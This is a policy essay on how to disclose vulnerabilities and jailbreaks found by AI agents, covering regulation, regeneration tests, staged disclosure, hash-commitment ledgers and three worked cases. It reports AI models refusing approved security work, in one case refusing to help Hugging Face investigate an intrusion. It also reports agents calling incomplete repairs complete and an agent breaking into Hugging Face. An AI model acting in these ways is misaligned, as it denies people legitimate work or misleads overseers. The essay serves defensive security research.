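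A private report from Project Zero or Anthropic doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline. The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission, so an unsuccessful attempt might not count. The Act therefore doesn't limit an ordinary embargo, but it can force a manufacturer to tell authorities and users about a flaw before the embargo ends.

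From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also repair flaws without delay and publish information about them once an update is available. In justified cases they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. Anthropic also allows time for this, but Project Zero no longer will. Volunteers who write free software outside any commercial activity are mostly exempt. Organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties, which can include reporting exploited flaws.

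China's 2021 rules on flaws in network products require much earlier reporting. A company must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. Researchers normally may not publish a flaw before the company offers a remedy, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A researcher in China who found the next PHP flaw could therefore tell PHP's developers but not Cloudflare.

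## What could replace the choice between publishing and withholding

A deadline determines when a finder publishes. The finder can separately decide what to publish, who sees it first and how to prove that the attack exists. Organisations already do much of this, though rarely all at once. Nobody appears to test before publication whether agents can rediscover the attack, so the test described below is a proposal, as are the combinations for the three cases that follow.

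### Testing whether agents can regenerate an attack

Finders often argue that attackers could easily get a method anyway, but they rarely test this claim. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes how agents can identify anonymous interview participants. It argues that publication adds little risk because suitable agents are widely available and the attack needs no special skill. It still withholds the prompts and code, partly because the attack is so easy.

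A regeneration test would replace this kind of argument with a measurement:

1. Choose a model that attackers can use, and give it only public information.
2. Set a budget for each run and write down in advance what counts as success.
3. Run the agent many times, starting afresh each time, and count the successes.

Suppose the finder of the Snapbarn flaw runs an agent ten times at $100 a run, and it never finds the flaw. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of ten failures in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$, which falls below 5 per cent only when $p$ exceeds 26 per cent. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the test can't rule out a success rate of up to 26 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would need about four runs and spend $386 on average.

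With $n$ failures in a row, the highest success rate that the test can't rule out is roughly $3/n$. A finder who spends $B$ on failed runs can therefore rule out only an average regeneration cost below about $B/3$. Showing that an attack costs at least $100,000 to regenerate would take about $300,000 of failed runs. Published experiments usually spend far less. David and Gervais found that GPT-5.5 missed an OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, but its attempts cost only about $3.40 on average. Those failures rule out little more than an average cost below $5.

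Successes are more informative. If three of the ten Snapbarn runs find the flaw, anyone with the same agent can expect to find it for a few hundred dollars, and almost certainly for less than $2,000.

The result also depends on what the agent is given. In AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight small models tested detected a FreeBSD flaw when given only the code that contained it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes another test in which several models received the whole file and none found the flaw. A finder should therefore run the test under two conditions, once with what is public today and once with the planned announcement added. The difference in success rates estimates how much the announcement reveals. Ten runs per condition are too few, because a rise from one success to four could easily be chance.

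Testing the same agent on flaws that are already public also helps show how good it is, though the model may remember their fixes from training. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), in which agents found 58 of 228 known flaws, checks for this by comparing the date of each fix with the model's training cutoff. The comparison flagged 27 of 248 findings as possibly remembered.

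The strongest objection is that attackers may try harder than the finder did. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports that a better search harness let ordinary commercial models and the open-weight GLM 5.1 replicate findings that had made Claude Mythos Preview famous. Chance also affects the results. In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, two open-weight models seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw until the researcher reran the test. Simecek and colleagues found slightly more flaws with one pass by each of four models than with four passes by the best one, so a finder should divide the runs among several models.

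Safeguards can make an attack look harder to regenerate than it is. When Zhang and colleagues tested agents on Android apps, Claude Opus 5 refused in 42 per cent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 25 per cent, even though the researchers had Anthropic's approval for security work. A test of how easily agents can regenerate an attack should therefore use a model that doesn't refuse.

Testing could also leak the finding if the AI company keeps the prompts and trains on them, as Stanley feared. Running a downloaded model offline, with saved copies of the public documents, avoids this. This test is also fairly realistic now that attackers can download models as capable as GLM-5.3. The result goes out of date when somebody releases a better model, so a finder who keeps withholding has to repeat the test.

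### Deciding separately about each component

A finder can publish the defence long before the attack. For Snapbarn, a reasonable order would be:

| Component | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| Warning and temporary defence | As soon as the defence works |
| Measurements, such as how many programs have similar flaws | With the warning, without naming unfixed programs |
| Location of the flaw | With the fix, which reveals it anyway |
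| Working exploit | After most galleries have installed the fix |
| General attack algorithm | When agents can regenerate it, or when other maintainers have had time to use it |
| Search harness | Last, unless equally good ones are already public |

Researchers already divide their material in similar ways. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) tests agents on an application with unpatched flaws. It withholds the application's identity and the working attacks but publishes pooled results, edited prompts, and the name of the harness, which was already open source. Heldt and colleagues withheld their patches as well as their exploit instructions, because a patch for an undisclosed flaw would reveal the flaw.

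Maple and colleagues published the scoring rules and error rates of the automated judge that scores models' answers, but withheld its prompts and decision thresholds so that developers can't tune a model to get higher scores from it.

The main drawback is that outsiders can't fully check the results. Heldt and colleagues concede that their restrictions limit how far others can repeat the experiments. The components also overlap, since even a summary of a jailbreak paper can reveal most of the method. A finder can check for this by adding each component to the regeneration test before publishing it.

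### Staged audiences with fixed dates

Staged disclosure, as in OpenAI's five-stage plan, means telling the maintainer first, then organisations that can protect many users, and then everyone. It is meant to prevent a repeat of Copy Fail, whose disclosure left vendors, projects and users scrambling, according to *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure*.

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a shared team for handling flaws in important open-source software. Its 19 founding members include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and JPMorganChase. The team will work privately with maintainers on fixes and help operators of critical infrastructure install them. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will release the fix itself.

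Arrangements like this can favour insiders. Organisations join Akrites by contributing money or engineers, so a company that can contribute neither is less likely to get early warning. Project Glasswing had a similar problem, because its partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026, Anthropic allowed them to share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds that regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme excluded most financial supervisors.

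Maintainers may also distrust the people who coordinate. A Gentoo developer wrote on the oss-security mailing list that they had heard Akrites would publish its own version of any project that fixed flaws too slowly. Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that Akrites would do this only for packages with no active maintainer. The rumour was wrong, but even false rumours can harm a scheme that depends on volunteers' cooperation.

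Fixed dates limit the insiders' advantage, because companies that have already protected themselves otherwise have little reason to hurry. The finder could set the timetable on the first day, for example by reporting the Snapbarn flaw on 1 March, giving hosting companies a filter on 20 March and publishing the fix on 1 April. If someone else reported the flaw or an attack occurred, the later steps would happen sooner.

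A general attack algorithm is harder to disclose in stages because it affects many projects. When Anthropic finds a pattern of flaws across many projects, it aims to give every maintainer the information and help they need before publishing. If it waited for all of them, the slowest maintainer would determine when it could publish.

### Hash commitments and Anthropic's ledger

A finder who waits may lose the credit to someone who publishes first. A hash commitment reduces this risk by using a hash function, which turns any document into a short fingerprint. The same document always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover the document from its fingerprint or find another document that matches it.

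Anthropic uses hash commitments in its public ledger of flaws that Claude models have found. According to Anthropic, the process works like this:

1. Anthropic writes a record of the flaw that includes the project, the location, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and a separate fingerprint of the code that demonstrates it.
2. It puts the record into a standard format, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them, because one extra space would change the result.
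3. It applies the hash function SHA-3-512, which produces a fingerprint of 512 bits, and publishes this with a date.
4. After reporting the flaw to the maintainer, it adds the discovery date and the severity ratings.
5. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and normally publishes the full record.
6. Anyone can then calculate the record's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the ledger.

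If the two match, the record is the one that Anthropic committed to, and nobody has altered it since.

The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, and Anthropic says it never removes a fingerprint, even if it withdraws the finding. A dishonest finder could commit to a thousand guesses and reveal only the correct ones, but a permanent list would show how many commitments the finder had abandoned or never revealed.

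The dates are less reliable. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and it can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or published the fingerprint. Outsiders therefore can't use it to tell whether Anthropic found a flaw before a rival. The ledger proves only that the record existed by the time somebody else saved a copy of its fingerprint. An independent timestamping service would solve this.

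A commitment to a short secret can also give the secret away. If Snapbarn's finder published a fingerprint of just the faulty file's name, an attacker could calculate the fingerprints of all 2,000 file names and look for the match. Adding a long random string to the document prevents this. Anthropic's records contain too much detail for anyone to guess them in full.

The strongest objection is that a fingerprint doesn't show that the flaw is real. Until the finder reveals the record, nobody else can tell a serious flaw from a false alarm. A zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, can show that an attack works while keeping it secret. David and Gervais left some of Anthropic's most dramatic claims out of their experiment because they were available only as fingerprints, so nobody could inspect the flaws themselves.

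Commitments also don't force anyone to reveal anything. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline and still secret, with another 168 due within a month. Garrity also complained that the ledger lacked the FreeBSD flaw from Anthropic's first announcement. Anthropic has since added the flaw.

### Vetted access to attack material

Some researchers give sensitive material only to people they approve. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026), which concerns attacks on agents that use add-on skills, leaves the dangerous text out of its public version. The terms for its data forbid redistribution and commercial use. Maple and colleagues suggest confidential appendices and secure stores of evidence, so that independent reviewers can check a result without making the attack public.

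A stricter version is structured access, a term that Happe and colleagues take from Toby Shevlane. Approved people never receive a copy of the dangerous tool, but use it through an interface whose owner can record and limit what they do. This would suit a search harness, which could scan a maintainer's program and return only the flaws. Structured access works poorly for jailbreaks, because anyone who submits their own model for testing can record the prompts it receives.

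If agents can rebuild a jailbreak in half an hour, vetting applicants delays only the honest ones. It can also exclude people with an urgent need. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, Claude Opus refused to help Hugging Face investigate, according to Happe and colleagues, and the company used an open-weight model instead. Vetting is more useful for material that agents repeatedly fail to regenerate and that only a few people need, such as the prompts behind a new family of jailbreaks.

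### A tested fix with the report

Lucas Holt wrote on the oss-security list that anyone who reports a flaw publicly should at least include a possible patch made with their AI. Anthropic labels its candidate patches to show where they came from and offers to help maintainers finish them. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, a security executive at JPMorganChase said the industry owed maintainers well-tested fixes. The executive also wanted Akrites to count the patches that users install rather than those that developers publish.

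For Snapbarn, a proper test would check that the malicious picture no longer works, that ordinary pictures still upload and that a fresh agent can't get around the patch. The agent that wrote the patch shouldn't judge it, because Heldt and colleagues found that agents often report incomplete repairs as complete.

However, maintainers can't safely accept patches from strangers. Happe and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide a new flaw in a supposed fix. They cite research that found that such an attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and that automated defences detect only about 62 per cent of attempts. Somebody therefore still has to read every patch, but Stanley describes a review process already "bursting at the seams".

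An attack algorithm has no single fix, but its finder could run it on other image-processing programs and send each program's maintainers the flaws found in it, with patches. The maintainers would get most of the benefit without receiving the algorithm. The finder would have to pay for the computing and persuade the maintainers of hundreds of projects to respond.

### Case one: a software bug with a patch ready

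Suppose Snapbarn's maintainer has finished version 4.2. The finder has already published a hash commitment and supplied a tested fix, so the remaining decisions are whether to warn hosting companies before the release and when to publish the malicious picture.

If the maintainer releases the fix today, attackers can build an exploit from it almost immediately. Suppose gallery owners install the fix at a steady pace over 30 days. On average, half the galleries are vulnerable during that time, so attackers do as much harm as they would in 15 days with every gallery vulnerable. A week's private notice might help the hosting companies prepare and shorten installation to 20 days, which would reduce the harm after the release to 10 days' worth. But attackers might rediscover the flaw during that week.

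| | Harm before release | Harm after release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release today | 0 | 15 days | 15 days |
| One week's notice, rediscovery takes 30 days on average | 0.8 days | 10 days | 10.8 days |
| One week's notice, rediscovery takes one day on average | 6 days | 10 days | 16 days |

People who agree on all the principles can therefore disagree about the notice, because they estimate differently how fast attackers are and how much the hosting companies would do with a week. Bachmeyer argued that if an embargo causes delay, the prudent choice is to refuse one for any flaw found with a language model. This position fits the last row of the table. A regeneration test would help here, since if an agent finds the flaw in three runs out of ten, that is a good reason to release the fix today.

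They could also disagree about whether to publish the picture that takes over the server. Server owners want it so they can test their filters, but unskilled attackers would benefit from it more than anyone. One compromise is to publish a picture that only crashes the server, though vandals could use that too.

### Case two: a jailbreak that works on open-weight models

Suppose a researcher finds a method that makes most open-weight models answer harmful requests. Nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded, so there is no fix to wait for. The researcher can still warn the companies that run services on the current models and the developers, who can train their next models to resist the method.

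A test of whether AI agents can rediscover an attack method should count any method that works about as well, because an attacker doesn't need the original one. Suppose agents with access to the published literature find an equivalent method in eight runs out of ten. Withholding the description then protects people only from attackers who can't run an agent. In that case, the researcher could publish the description, the success rates pooled across models and any filter that blocks the attack, but give the exact prompts only to approved researchers.

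If no agent rediscovers the method in testing, it may belong to a new family, and keeping it secret could protect people for much longer. The researcher could publish a hash commitment, share the method privately with developers, and repeat the test after each major model release. They could then publish the method once agents start to rediscover it, because the case for secrecy would be much weaker. This trigger only replaces a fixed publication date, and a researcher who dislikes publishing could put it off by running tests too weak to succeed.

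Even with the same test results, one person might publish an attack method because anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals. Another might withhold it to protect services that use those models and people whom novices could harm with a ready-made attack. They may also disagree about which outcomes to count. Under Maple and colleagues' worst-case rule, a small chance of helping someone build a weapon can outweigh a large benefit to ordinary defenders, but someone who compares expected harms might publish.

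### Case three: a cheaper attack on a cipher in use

In a real example of this case, US agencies said on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had made discoveries that affected "some cryptography currently in use". *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that the agencies named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had found the weaknesses. The companies had worked independently and had told the US government, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto* (Ferris, 2026).

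OpenAI and Anthropic will not publish their methods, and will move their own systems to new cryptography by mid-2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). They also haven't said which algorithms the weaknesses affect, what an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where*).

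Researchers had recently published two other attacks on cryptography that were much safer to disclose. In November, Google DeepMind announced cheaper attacks on 1024-bit RSA keys, an old standard, while keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, which nobody was using. The cipher in this case protects much of the internet and would take years to replace, so there is a strong argument for keeping the method secret.

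Defenders can act without having the attack method. BagheeraAltered reports that Cloudflare has brought forward its full move to quantum-resistant cryptography from 2029 to 2027. Chrome will stop trusting one common type of key in website certificates on 15 March 2027. In practice, disclosure is being decided separately for each component, with the defence made public and the attack kept secret.

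Secrecy about everything else has been harmful. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how speculation spread in late November until Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining claims that somebody had broken RSA-2048. Stone found no public evidence for those claims and warned that "quantum-proof wallet" offers were scams. Silence had already been a clue in October, when *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) relayed the observation that OpenAI's list of 376 mathematics papers contained no cryptography.

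The companies could reduce the uncertainty without publishing the method. If the attack is practical, they could break a public challenge key that nobody else can break. If it isn't, independent experts could read the method in confidence and publish an estimate of the resources it would require. A hash commitment with an independent timestamp would later show what each company knew and when.

They could also test how long the secret is likely to last. If $3 million of attempts by downloadable models all failed, that would rule out an average rediscovery cost below about $1 million for attackers using the same models and methods. But two companies made such discoveries independently within months. If they found the same weaknesses, a third organisation with a model of similar strength might find them too, even if downloadable models can't.

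Even with those results, people with different responsibilities would disagree about how much to publish. A hospital that can replace only some of its systems this year needs to know which algorithm is weakest. Someone worried about criminals would keep even the algorithm's name secret, because criminals could use it to decide where to search. Someone who thinks hostile governments already have the attack would publish more, since secrecy would then mostly keep defenders uninformed. A fixed publication date is harder to justify for a cipher than for software, because it might arrive while hospitals and banks are still replacing the cipher. A review date tied to how much internet traffic still uses the old cipher would be safer, though it would give slow organisations less reason to hurry.

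### Who should decide

The finder usually decides whether to publish, because the finder has the information first. That works reasonably well for ordinary software flaws, where a standard policy limits what the finder can do, but less well for attacks that nobody can prevent with a fix. Researchers gain from publishing, and a company may gain from keeping its method to itself or from appearing to have a dangerous one.

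Vendors know the most about how long a repair will take, but they have an interest in delay. Before publishing their jailbreak results, Maple and colleagues consulted many people, including outside experts and child-safety specialists in Europe and North America. But they allowed the developers of the tested models to refuse publication only if their licences or terms of use prohibited such tests, and none did.

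Journals and conferences could require every submission to include a structured assessment of how much the work helps attackers and defenders, what safeguards it has and whether anyone could withdraw the material later, as Happe and colleagues recommend. This would make authors think about misuse before they submit, but it would do little about papers, code and blog posts that researchers put online without submitting them to a journal or conference.

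Governments can warn everyone at once and see intelligence about attacks that finders can't. But they may also want to use an unpublished attack for spying, and a finder who tells one government gives it an advantage over others. Export controls may also hinder research. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and related technology, added intrusion software to the list of exports they control. According to Happe and colleagues, critics objected that the rule hindered researchers from sharing vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to implement it as written, and the countries later narrowed it.

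For an attack with no quick fix, the best choice is probably an independent panel whose members gain from neither publication nor silence. Tangermann describes the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 experts from institutions that include MIT, Stanford and Johns Hopkins. But a panel can easily leak. An Anthropic engineer set off much of the November speculation by sharing a link to a page for a statement that the group had not yet published.

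The life sciences have used such panels for years. Their rules for "dual-use research of concern" cover work that people could misuse to cause serious harm, for example by making a disease more dangerous. The US policy of 2012 applied to 15 named pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, so a laboratory could tell in advance whether it needed a review. Happe and colleagues suggest similar review boards for the most dangerous security research, such as work on a model that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself. They note that the expense of a biological laboratory limits how many people can repeat an experiment, whereas almost anyone can pay for a language model. A review board for AI attacks would therefore control a much smaller share of the people who could make the same discovery.

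A panel reviewing attacks that AI agents can rediscover would also have to decide faster, within days. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. It reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and the second paper appeared in June, six months after the original request. If agents rediscover an attack after 30 days on average, the chance that it stays secret through a six-month review is about 0.25 per cent.
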